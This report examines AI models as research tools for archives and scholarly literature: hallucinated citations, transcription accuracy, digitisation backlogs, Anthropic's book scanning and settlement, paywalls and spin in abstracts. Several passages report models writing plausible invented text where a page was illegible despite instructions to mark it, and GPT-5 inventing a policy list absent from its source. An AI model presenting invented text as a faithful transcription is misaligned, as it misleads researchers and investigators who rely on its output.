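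The Library of Virginia therefore planned to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. Falls also expected to limit the time her staff spend on verification. A limit seems unavoidable, but it means staff will sometimes stop looking for a real document because its citation is wrong. Much of the early checking relies on online catalogues, so a chatbot with web search could do it too, and only the last step, opening the box, requires access to the paper records.

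### Chatbots as guides to collections

McQuirter also sees a benefit in chatbots. When he used them, they mentioned Hagley's collections in answer to questions that might not have led researchers to the library through an ordinary search. He welcomes the extra interest and asks readers to check what they find against Hagley's own databases before requesting it.

Readers can reduce the risk by asking a model which types of source might exist and where. *The AI-Augmented Research Process* (2025), a guide to using AI in historical work, recommends this approach and gives the example of a question about the records of philanthropic networks in 1930s Shanghai. It lists tax rolls, guild minutes and orphanage reports among the kinds of source a model might suggest. Such questions suit a model better than requests for a document number, because catalogues and history books discuss types of record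 repeatedly. If a suggestion is wrong, the reader has wasted a catalogue search.

Software can help locate documents it has never read. Archivists keep papers in the order an office filed them, so documents in the same box tend to concern related matters. Oard used this to build a search tool for 35 boxes of the Brazil files. He described each box by the text on the first pages of three scanned documents, then had the program guess which box another document came from, based on its first page. The first guess was right 27.9% of the time, against 2.9% for random guessing, and one of the first two was right 40.4% of the time. These results are also guesses, but they give the reader a ranked list of real boxes to try.

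### Assistants that answer from an archive's own documents

Some archives now offer assistants that retrieve passages from their scanned holdings. Akselrad and Proctor's tool, INDRA, is a strict version for the company documents described above. A researcher chooses the documents, and a version of Claude receives their text but has no access to the web. A script that uses no language model then checks every quotation against the source text and removes fabricated ones before the researcher sees the answer. INDRA also labels claims that come from the model's training and reports when the chosen documents do not contain an answer.

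In Akselrad and Proctor's tests, INDRA fabricated none of 3,643 quotations. Sonnet 5 fabricated only a handful when it had the same documents but not these safeguards, so the documents probably account for most of the improvement over the earlier 65%. The safeguards made more difference to attribution. Sonnet 5 alone attributed real quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2% with a heavy one, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% for INDRA.

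Historians can also write the answers in advance. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for civil rights collections at the University of South Carolina, starting with the papers of newspaper publisher John Henry McCray. For questions open to interpretation, three history students answered independently, a scholar merged their answers, and another expert graded the result. Aydin and colleagues then compared three approaches: looking up prepared answers, using small language models, and combining the two.

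The lookup system scored best on 50 factual questions, but this was almost guaranteed because its developers had set it up with those same questions. The scores also measured similarity of wording, which is only a rough guide to truth. More usefully, a language model trained on McCray's papers gave better factual answers than similar models that had not been trained on them, although it could not cite its sources. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that prepared answers are reliable but don't help a researcher with a question that nobody foresaw.

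The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg already offer AI assistants to the public. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, a study in history and philosophy, examined their instructions, marketing and public reception. It did not measure how often the assistants make mistakes. Its main finding is that providers blur the distinction between finding documents and interpreting them. For example, the Parliament's assistant prompted users to search for documents but also suggested questions such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?"

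According to the study, users may mistake a summary of a few documents for an account of what happened. The Parliament's assistant drew on at most ten documents per answer, chosen from 75,000 quality-checked files out of a total of 1.5 million. One LinkedIn user nonetheless welcomed it as history that was "not filtered, not opinionated". A few comments can't show how common this mistake is, but the remedies are simple. Archives could tell users how many documents an answer draws on, and could call the result a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. Even if a search finds nothing, the undigitised files may still contain relevant material.

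### Errors in reading old records

A model can misjudge the past even when it has the right document. When Akselrad and Proctor gave INDRA extracts from Exxon's employee magazines, it quoted them accurately but treated company propaganda as reliable evidence. In one session it concluded that Exxon had treated climate as an "actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". Historians have shown that the company was campaigning against the scientific consensus by the 1980s.

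In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) looked for reading errors on a larger scale. They used passages from tambora.org, a database of weather descriptions from chronicles, newspapers and official records, mostly in German. Climate historians have rated the temperature of each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to the local norm. Creanga and Dinu gave six models 702 passages from 1500 to 2000, one at a time, and asked for a rating on the same scale. They then subtracted the historians' rating from the model's, so a positive difference means that the model judged the month too warm.

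| Model | Average difference, 1500–1599 | Average difference, 1900–1949 | Trend per century, 1500–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | +1.01 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | +0.59 | +0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | +0.66 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | +0.59 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | +0.64 | +0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | +0.20 | +0.13 |

All six models rated months before 1800 too cold on average, so the paper's subtitle, *LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth*, is misleading about the oldest sources. The warm errors were mainly for months in the first half of the twentieth century. Claude's ratings were slightly too cold overall.

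The models had each passage in the prompt, so missing records did not cause this trend. Creanga and Dinu attribute it to an assumption of present-day warmth that the models apply to every text. To check whether the models were instead working out the period from dates, the researchers removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and repeated the test on four models, and the trends barely changed.

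That result makes explicit dates an unlikely cause, but it gives little support to the proposed one. If a model assumed modern warmth everywhere, its ratings would be too warm in every century, but they were too cold in the early ones. Something about the passages probably changes over time. Creanga and Dinu mention possibilities such as archaic spelling, the statistical style of later weather reports, and shifts in what people meant by a severe frost. They also sampled passages from before and after 1900 differently, although they checked whether this affected the result by comparing cold months with cold months and warm months with warm ones.

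The trend accounts for only 1–5% of the variation in the models' errors. Gemini was off by an average of 1.72 points on twentieth-century passages, and by 1.44 when it was shown three similar passages with their ratings. A simple statistical method that weighs the words in a passage, trained on about 4,000 older examples, was off by 0.90 on a slightly larger set.

Some of the larger errors may reflect what a single passage leaves out. Gemini rated a report of a flood in July 1983 at about −1, while the historians rated the month +3. A report about a flood need not mention that the month was hot. Other errors were plain misreadings. Gemini rated a report of an ice jam in January 1942 at +2.5, when the correct rating was −3.

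The small trend could mislead a climate historian more than these large mistakes, because random errors tend to cancel out over many passages and a trend does not. Someone who used Gemini's ratings to compare the sixteenth century with the early twentieth would overstate the warming between them by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, even if every passage had been digitised and correctly transcribed.

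## Turning paper into machine-readable text

Before a language model can learn from a paper record, somebody has to make an image of it, turn the image into text, and include the text in the model's training data. A model with a search tool can use the text without being trained on it, if the text is online and indexed. Software can now transcribe some kinds of document cheaply and accurately, but most archival paper has never been scanned.

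### How much paper one archive has online

On 8 April 2026 the US National Archives, which keeps the federal government's permanent records, held 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had 500,406,333 digitised pages in its online catalogue, about 3.7% as many. The percentage is rough because a piece of paper can have writing on both sides and the digitised pages may include photographs and maps.

The National Archives' *Record Group Explorer*, an online chart of federal records, gives the share as 3.78% for the same month, based on 462,469,885 scans out of an estimated 12,247,035,237 pages. It counts only scans of textual pages, which probably explains why its scan total is 38 million lower than the catalogue's. The page total is a rough estimate, because staff calculated it by multiplying the volume of textual records in cubic feet by 2,500, an average based on the capacity of a standard storage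 box. If the true average were 2,000 pages per cubic foot, the total would fall to 9.8 billion and the share online would rise to 4.7%.

The National Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets targets of 500 million pages online by the end of September 2026 and 750 million by the end of September 2030. The archives had already reached the first target in April. The target rises by 70 million pages in the first year and 60 million in each year after that. At 60 million a year, digitizing the remaining 13 billion pieces of paper would take about 217 years. Using the Explorer's figures, it would take 196 years.

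Both calculations assume that no more paper arrives. In 2024 the archives took in 88,498 cubic feet of analogue records. At 2,500 pages per cubic foot, that would be about 221 million pages, more than three times what they plan to digitise in a year. Some of these records were surely film or other non-paper material, and the flow should shrink as agencies finish moving to electronic records, but for now the backlog is probably growing.

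### Where records get stuck

Archives have to choose which records to scan because their money is limited. The US National Archives plans to give priority to records of high public interest, and outside funders have their own preferences. For example, a $10 million federal grant will help the University of Virginia put documents from the founding of the United States online (Cole, 2026, *Digitizing the Documents That Built a Nation*). The project goes beyond the letters of famous people, but historians have written so much about the period that models already have a great deal of second-hand coverage of it. Records such as a county's drainage permits are unlikely to attract that much funding, even though a model may have no coverage of them at all.

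Archives can also become harder to visit before anyone scans their contents. The Twelve Key's *NARA in the News…. and What You Can Do* (2026) described a campaign against the proposed closure of the National Archives' facility in San Bruno, California.

Privacy and secrecy can delay the release of records that are already digital. The US National Archives has more than 33 billion electronic records, but staff must review restricted material before releasing it. The agency's plan describes its backlogs of freedom of information requests as exceptionally large. The agency hopes AI will speed up the review.

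After every page of an archive has been photographed, a person still has to decide whether each one is safe to publish, which is the slowest part of the work. Uruguay's Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million pages on microfilm, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies during the military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The country's human rights institution authorised the release of 175 page images for research on transcription, about one page in 17,000, as Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. People first reviewed each of these pages by hand to exclude sensitive personal information. The 175 pages are a research sample, so they don't show how much of the archive a visitor can read.

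Once a transcript is on the open web, a developer may collect it without any arrangement with the archive. Generative Lives' *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* reports that the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl contained about 150,000 words of depositions from the English High Court of Admiralty, dating from 1648 to 1669. The MarineLives project had transcribed them and put them online. The article mentions signs that Google's Gemini 3 had trained on these transcripts, but this is a guess because Google has not published its training data.

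Copyright is a smaller obstacle for government records than for books, since works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States. But archives also hold letters and photographs by private people, and these may still be in copyright.

### Reading English handwriting

The usual measure of a transcription's accuracy is its character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate applies the same calculation to words and is higher because a single wrong letter or comma makes the whole word wrong.

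In November 2025 the historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. The set came to about 10,000 words and included letters, legal papers, minutes and journals from North America and Britain. They chose documents they thought were not in the model's training data and ran each one ten times.

In Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries reports that the model got 1.67% of characters and 4.42% of words wrong on the strict measure, which counts any difference from the correct text. About three-quarters of the errors involved punctuation, capital letters, formatting, or text that was ambiguous or illegible. Without these, the rates were 0.69% and 1.33%. The table compares the strict results with others Humphries reports.

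| Transcriber | Material | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | The 50 handwritten documents | 1.67% | 4.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The 50 handwritten documents | 4.28% | 9.03% |
| OpenAI's model | The 50 handwritten documents | 16.81% | 23.51% |
| Transkribus, without extra training | English documents | 8% | 20% |
| Transkribus, trained on dozens of sample pages | Handwritten documents | about 3% | 6–8% |
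| Experienced typists, 1980s | Typewritten text | 0.95% | not given |
| Novice typists, 1980s | Typewritten text | 3.2% | not given |

Transkribus is specialised software that archives and historians have used for years. Even after Transkribus was given extra training, Gemini made fewer errors, although the two were tested on different pages. The comparison with human typists is even less direct, because they copied typewritten text, which is easier to read than handwriting, and Humphries does not report asking anyone to transcribe the same 50 documents. Professional transcription services guarantee that no more than 1% of characters will be wrong in legible text, and Gemini's strict score falls a little short of that.

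Humphries found that in 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced something on the page with something more probable, such as a standard spelling. Another 6% were wrong names and numbers, but a wrong date is more likely to mislead a historian than a corrected spelling is. Names and numbers are also arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's sense, so if the ink is unclear, the model usually can't work out from the surrounding text whether a clerk wrote 1765 or 1766.

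Transcription cost about one cent a page. At that price, transcribing the 500 million pages the US National Archives has online would cost around $5 million, or half the Virginia grant. Dense pages and checking the results would add to the cost.

In 2026 Humphries tested a way to check transcriptions without proofreading everything. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes how he compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and checked the original page wherever they differed. The Gemini 3 Pro text had 139 wrong words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The models disagreed in 374 places, about 4% of the text, and 106 of the 139 errors were in those places. Correcting them reduced the word error rate to 3.53% on the strict measure and 0.33% on the looser one.

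The other 33 errors survived because all three models made the same mistake. For example, they all wrote "Moose" where the author had written "Mooss". About a third of the shared errors were corrected spellings like this, and another third involved page numbers or damaged paper. Only three were misread dates or numbers. Agreement between models is therefore useful evidence that a transcription is right, but only a person who looks at the page can catch a mistake that all the models make.

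### Harder documents

Humphries limited his claim to English. In *METATR*, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) tested the broader claim that computers can now read any document. They gave 16 systems 453 images in 29 languages, ranging from medieval prayer books to modern news articles. Gemini 3 Pro again did best, but it got 17.6% of characters wrong in printed documents and 28.5% in handwritten ones.

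These averages hide enormous differences between collections. Gemini 3 Pro's error rates were:

| Handwritten collection | Date | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English documents from DIY History | Not given | 4.3% |
| French personal writings | 1914–1918 | 5.4% |
| Norwegian letters and diaries | 19th–20th centuries | 8.3% |
| Dutch ships' journals and logbooks | 16th–18th centuries | 49.7% |
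| German administrative records | 1470–1805 | 56.3% |

Some of the difference from Humphries's results comes from how each team ran the test. Boillet and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same short instruction and kept the default settings, as an ordinary user might. Humphries wrote detailed instructions and set Gemini's reasoning to the minimum, having found that longer reasoning made its transcriptions much worse. But better settings are unlikely to close the whole gap between 56% and 2%. The scoring also heavily penalizes reading columns in the wrong order, even if every letter is correct. Most collections in the test had only about ten images, so one or two very bad pages could change a rate considerably.

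Later work has not shown that the problem is solved. In August 2026, the best of 18 models scored 71.85% on *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of handwritten text, tables and formulas. A month later, *ExpertHTR* (2026), which proposes a method for reading whole handwritten pages, still described difficult historical handwriting as a particular challenge for general models.

A low median error rate can also hide serious mistakes, as Gardella and colleagues found with the Uruguayan pages. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional program. But Qwen's average error rate was 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same fragment.

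Those failures are easy to notice, but others produced fluent Spanish that was wrong. Models added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the original was clearly legible. Where a passage was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words, even though they had been instructed to mark such passages as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same passage, which suggests that the words came from their training and not from the image, and that Humphries's method of comparing models would catch many of these inventions.

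A false name changes only a few characters on a page, so it hardly affects the error rate, but in an archive used to investigate a dictatorship's crimes, it could send an investigator after the wrong person. Gardella and colleagues did not count how often such errors occurred. To keep sensitive images away from outside companies, they tested only models they could run on their own computers, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Humphries found no invented text in his English documents.

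Commercial models have invented text when reading documents in other languages. Wang and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive*, tested three of them on five clear clippings from Chinese newspapers of 1945. The columns run from top to bottom and from right to left, and wrap around pictures and headlines. Doubao, a Chinese model, recognised characters well but often read the columns in reverse order. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the headline of an article about re-educating Japanese prisoners, failed to follow the columns below, and produced a ten-point list of policies that used modern terms and did not appear in the article.

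Gemini 3 followed the columns correctly but turned a call to "perform plays about Japanese bandit atrocities" into one to "perform daily meaningful plays". Wang and Yu think safety training led the model to soften the text, but one phrase is weak evidence for that. They also note that the old character for "bandit" is easy to confuse with the character for "daily", which might explain the error by itself.

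The Generative Lives article on Yiddish describes how quickly a good transcription can go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro received a letter from the 1940s one line at a time, with instructions to prioritize the writing on the page over context. In the first five lines, it got between 0% and 17% of characters wrong. In the next four, which described a locksmith's workshop, it began to invent text. It started to read a word for the locksmith's trade but wrote the greeting "Sholom Aleichem". It turned lathes into the verb "receive" and a milling machine into a threshing machine.

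The author suspects that Gemini's training text contained far more Jewish literature than Yiddish writing about machine tools. Telling the model that the letter described a locksmith's workshop and used technical words from Russian suppressed the errors. Most people who need a transcription couldn't give this hint, because they can't read the letter. The author couldn't read the script either, and found the mistakes by comparing the output with a transcription by Gavin Beinart-Smollan, a scholar of Yiddish.

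Even though the model had an image of the page in all of these cases, it made errors because it tended to write probable text where the original was hard to read or unusual. If an archive put such a transcript online, a search tool could find the invented passage and present it as a quotation. Unlike the invented references that librarians now receive, the passage would come with a genuine document number, so a reader would have to check the page itself, not just the catalogue, to find the error.

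### Project Panama

Books are much easier to turn into text than archives. Most are printed, they exist in many copies, and anyone can buy them. The most detailed public account of an AI company scanning them comes from a copyright lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic in 2024.

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections in 2021 and 2022. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal trouble as possible. Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings,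 trimmed the pages, scanned each book into a file of page images with searchable text, and threw the paper away.

More documents from the case became public in January 2026. According to a Washington Post report on them, excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan* (Price, 2026), Anthropic called the effort Project Panama internally, and staff wrote in a planning document that they wanted to keep the work secret. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on the project in about a year, often buying books in batches of tens of thousands. Staff also discussed approaching libraries, including the New York Public Library, but the Post could not establish whether they did.

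The court order does not give an exact number of books. If Anthropic bought only two million and they averaged 300 pages, it scanned 600 million pages, more than the US National Archives has ever put online. The estimate that the archives' backlog would take two centuries to scan therefore reflects budgets and working methods more than the limits of scanners. But an archive can't simply copy Anthropic's method, because it has to preserve its originals, many of which are the only copy, and check restricted records before releasing them.

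Anthropic trained each model on only some of the books it scanned. Its engineers looked at each book's language and subject and whether the author was famous, then selected the sets they thought would work best. Two models trained on different sets, each only a fraction of the total. According to the court, the company came to most value books with "good writing" of a kind an editor would approve. This kind of selection could easily leave out a dull but accurate directory of local tradesmen, even if the company had scanned it.

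### What the court allowed and what the settlement covered

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the suing authors' books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He compared the training to a person reading many books and then writing something new. The authors had not accused Claude of giving users copies of their work, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if it did.

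Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan the printed books it had bought, for a narrower reason. Each digital copy replaced a paper copy the company owned, took up less space and was searchable, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received it. Destroying the paper copies helped Anthropic's case because it kept the number of copies from increasing. Alsup did not accept that a plan to train models gave the company a right to build a permanent library of pirated books.

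The $1.5 billion settlement concerned those pirated copies. It pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them by July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several people or groups have since appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

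The $3,000 is therefore not the price of training on a book or scanning one that a company has bought. If other courts follow Alsup's reasoning, a developer could legally scan a second-hand paperback, paying only for the book and the labour. But his ruling does not bind other courts, and it applies only to US law.

Destroying books has also raised objections outside copyright law. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reported that more than a dozen civil society groups had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, to examine the practice. One concern is that large companies could be eliminating material their rivals need. This seems unlikely for a common paperback with thousands of surviving copies. It would matter more for a scarce book, since the text might survive mainly in a company's private files and readers would have fewer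 copies for checking a model's claims about it.

There is little evidence so far that developers are buying scarce books. Fortune (2026) described an unexplained bulk order emailed to a Dutch dealer in old and rare books, but the email did not mention AI.

### What books add

Libraries can supply books for training without destroying them. In June 2025 Harvard released Institutional Books, a collection of nearly one million volumes from its library that Google had scanned for its own book project. The collection contains only books that are no longer under copyright, so it is strongest on older writing and has little on subjects such as current medical practice.

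Scanned books can fill many of the gaps left by the web. They include local histories, technical manuals and memoirs that were never put online, and they give a model second-hand coverage of archives. Many of the facts in them appear in only one or two books, so they will still be rare in the training data, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that even a large model may fail to recall them. A search tool that could open the book would be more reliable, but Anthropic's scans, for example, were for use inside the company.

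Books leave out most of what is in the archives their authors used. A historian may spend months in a record office and quote only a few dozen documents. A county history might quote the minutes in which a village council refused to pay for a new well in 1931, but it would probably leave out who voted against the well and what else the council discussed that evening.

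## Research articles behind paywalls

A model may still learn the main result of a journal article its developer has not paid for, because researchers with access describe the result when they cite the article in work that is free to read. They describe millions of articles this way.

Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, measured how far this coverage reaches. He calls the process "human mining" because people who read paywalled work and cite it in open publications pass some of its content to software that may not read the original. He took 124 million journal articles published between 1945 and 2025 from the citation database Dimensions and used a second database, Unpaywall, to identify the open ones. He counted an article as open if its journal had published it as open access or a repository held a free copy, and counted the other 86.5 million as subscription articles.

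About one article in ten is free to read on the publisher's website but has no open licence. Hook counts these as subscription articles because a developer can't build a tool on access that the publisher could withdraw. His total of 86.5 million subscription articles therefore includes roughly 12 million that anyone can read online.

Open articles have cited 44% of the subscription articles at least once. Another 14% are cited only by other subscription articles, and 41% have no citations. Coverage is much better for recent work. Of the articles published in 2020, 52% are open, and open articles have cited another 27%.

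Open citations also arrive sooner now. The median wait for a first open citation was thirteen years for subscription articles published in 1990, seven for 2000, three for 2010 and one for 2020. The median wait for a first citation of any kind stayed at one to two years, so Hook attributes the change to the growth of open publishing. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because recent papers haven't been out long enough for the data to include long waits. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since papers from 2010 have had fifteen years to collect citations.

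The 44% is an upper bound on what open articles reveal, because Hook assumes that each article contains a single citable result and that one open citation is enough to convey it. He calls both assumptions generous. A citation that only lists an article among ten others on the same subject therefore counts as full coverage. Hook works for Digital Science, the company that owns Dimensions, and has made his code and result tables public.

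He also counts only what a machine may lawfully read, and some models have probably been trained on more. Some publishers sell articles to developers as training text, and developers have not always waited for permission. Anthropic, for example, downloaded pirated books. However, many open articles have licences that forbid commercial use. A developer who used only citing articles with permissive licences would still find descriptions of 79–88% of the covered subscription articles, depending on the year, but about half as many descriptions of each.

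### What citations preserved from one physics paper

Hook read the citing sentences for only one article, a physics paper published in 2000 by D. R. Smith and four colleagues. They reported the first composite material with both negative permeability (its response to magnetic fields) and negative permittivity (its response to electric fields). Some 2,066 open articles had cited the paper by the end of 2025.

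Someone who reads only the early citations can learn that the team combined an array of split metal rings with an array of wires, that this demonstrated a new class of "left-handed" materials, and that other physicists disputed the interpretation. The citing sentences omit the frequency band in which the material worked, the shape and size of its repeating unit, and everything in the figures. They contain enough for a paragraph on the history of the subject, but not enough to rebuild the material.

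The early citations are also the hardest to use lawfully. Of the first 68 open articles that cited the paper, 63 were unlicensed preprint copies of subscription papers. Later articles are more often licensed for reuse, but they tend to cite the paper alongside others without describing what it found.

Hook found errors in three citations from 2005. Two credited the paper with demonstrating negative refraction, in which waves bend the opposite way from usual on entering a material. That result came from a separate experiment reported in 2001. The mistake is easy to make, since theory predicts negative refraction in such a material, and D. R. Smith himself co-wrote one of the two articles that made it. The third citation credited the work to researchers who had written a different paper, although its reference list pointed to the right one.

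### How a repeated error becomes a confident answer

A model has no separate record of what the original paper reported. Chang and colleagues showed that each exposure to a statement makes the model more likely to produce it, and this happens whether or not the statement is true. If most available texts make the same error about a paywalled result, the model will give most of its probability to the wrong version.

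Such a model could be perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because they compare a model's probabilities with the text it learned from. Training it to abstain when unsure would not help, since it would not be unsure. Asking it the same question ten times would probably produce the same wrong answer each time. A search tool could make matters worse if the paper that could correct the error stayed behind the paywall and the search returned several articles that repeat it. Those articles would look like independent confirmation.

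Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references in medical writing against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of references do not properly support the claim attached to them and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source, with no improvement since the 1980s. The 16.9% includes cases where an author cited a review instead of the original study, so the claim itself may still be true.

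Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five authors describe the same paywalled trial, and each has an 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting it. If all five read the trial and work independently, the chance that three or more get it wrong is about 0.5%, and a model would be consistently misled only if they made the same mistake. If one author reads the trial and the other four copy the description, the chance that all five are wrong is 8%. A model trained on the five articles can't easily distinguish these cases. A paywalled article cited in only one open article carries the same 8% risk, with no second description to correct the first.

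Neither Hook nor Baethge and Jergas tested whether models learn these errors, so their work does not show how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that repetition helps when the repeated version is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were more accurate about the findings of frequently cited medical reviews.

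### Searching with a library login

Paywalls also limit search tools. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, using a subject whose literature they already knew completely. Schultz had earlier identified 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The team asked two AI agents to find articles containing the phrase, first without subscriptions and then with a login for the University of Manchester's library.

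| Agent | Found without login | Found with login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Most of the improvement came from Wiley journals. But the agents also met obstacles unrelated to payment. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of them without the login. Wiley has pre-2005 or so articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase misses them.

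In a broader comparison, Al Kalbani and colleagues found that five tools together returned 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. These figures overstate how much knowledge the tools missed, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing. But even the best tool found only 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it at any length.

The test covers one phrase in one field. It suggests that a researcher with library access can catch omissions by a model without it, but loses much of this advantage once she lets the model use her login. Without such access, a model's reading list will lean towards free work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of model-generated citations, found that open-access articles were over-represented.

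### When only the abstract is free

Publishers usually let anyone read an article's abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. An abstract gives the main result but leaves out most of the methods, many of the secondary results, and the discussion of what might have gone wrong.

For a brief overview, lacking an article's full text may not matter much. *Affinage*, a 2026 system that summarises what genes do, normally reads only abstracts. When its developers gave it full articles for a sample of genes, it extracted 16.2% more findings, but a model that compared the resulting summaries rated the two versions about equal. Lacking the full text is more serious for a doctor who needs to know which patients a trial excluded.

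An abstract may also sound more certain than the article. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main results in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

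Thelwall infers that a model that learns from abstracts will be overconfident. He did not test this directly, because he gave the model the whole article each time rather than the abstract alone. The study was also limited to eight journals from one publisher, MDPI.

### Spin

Besides leaving out caveats, some abstracts contain spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports, for example by emphasising a favourable secondary result when the main one was disappointing. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reviews earlier audits, which found spin in 47–71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

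*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin influences models more than experts. It used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of a cancer treatment when the trial had found no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract without spin, at about the same length, and replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "treatment A". In one abstract, they changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B" to say that it was "not more effective".

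Yun and colleagues showed both versions to 22 models and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when they read the version with spin. The difference was 0.71 points for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study, and every model was more susceptible to spin than these experts were.

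The models could often recognise spin when asked about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, although the average for all models was 67%. Even the models that were good at spotting spin gave inflated ratings when nobody mentioned it. The models also passed spin on when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language for lay readers. Three models acting as judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

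Changing the prompt removed much of the effect. When Yun and colleagues asked each model to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling the models which abstracts had spin reduced it only to 1.94.

The paired abstracts differed in content as well as tone, because the people who rewrote them sometimes added results that the original had omitted, such as the number of deaths in a breast cancer trial. A reader who has only the original can't know about these results, so some difference in the ratings is reasonable. But the added results don't explain why the models' ratings shifted so much more than those of experts who read the same abstracts. Yun and colleagues also tested 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o, and found a smaller average difference of 1.99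 points. They had no expert ratings to compare it with.

The best-known models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. In a more recent paper, Ajdovec and colleagues tested only small, older models on the narrower task of recognising whether researchers had reported the trial outcome they promised to measure.

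### Does full text help?

If abstracts mislead models, giving them whole articles might help. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, compared models given abstracts with models given whole articles, using a test called MedEvidence. They wrote its 284 questions from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and summarise their combined findings. For each question, a model had to say whether the rate of some outcome was higher, lower or similar with one treatment compared with another, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was not enough data.

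Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies that the reviewers had used, so the models did not have to find them. The researchers provided the full text of the 114 articles for which it was freely available and only the abstracts of the other 215. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time.

Polzak and colleagues then repeated the test with abstracts only. The best models generally did better with the full text, which raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 4.8%. But most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, improved by 24.8%. The researchers suggest that these models can't handle long documents.

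HuatuoGPT's result may also reflect how the test worked. The model had one of the smallest limits on text length in the study, so it had to read long articles in pieces and revise its answer after each one. More than 40% of its answers in the main test were not in the required format, and Polzak and colleagues marked these as wrong. A shorter prompt may have made the instructions easier to follow.

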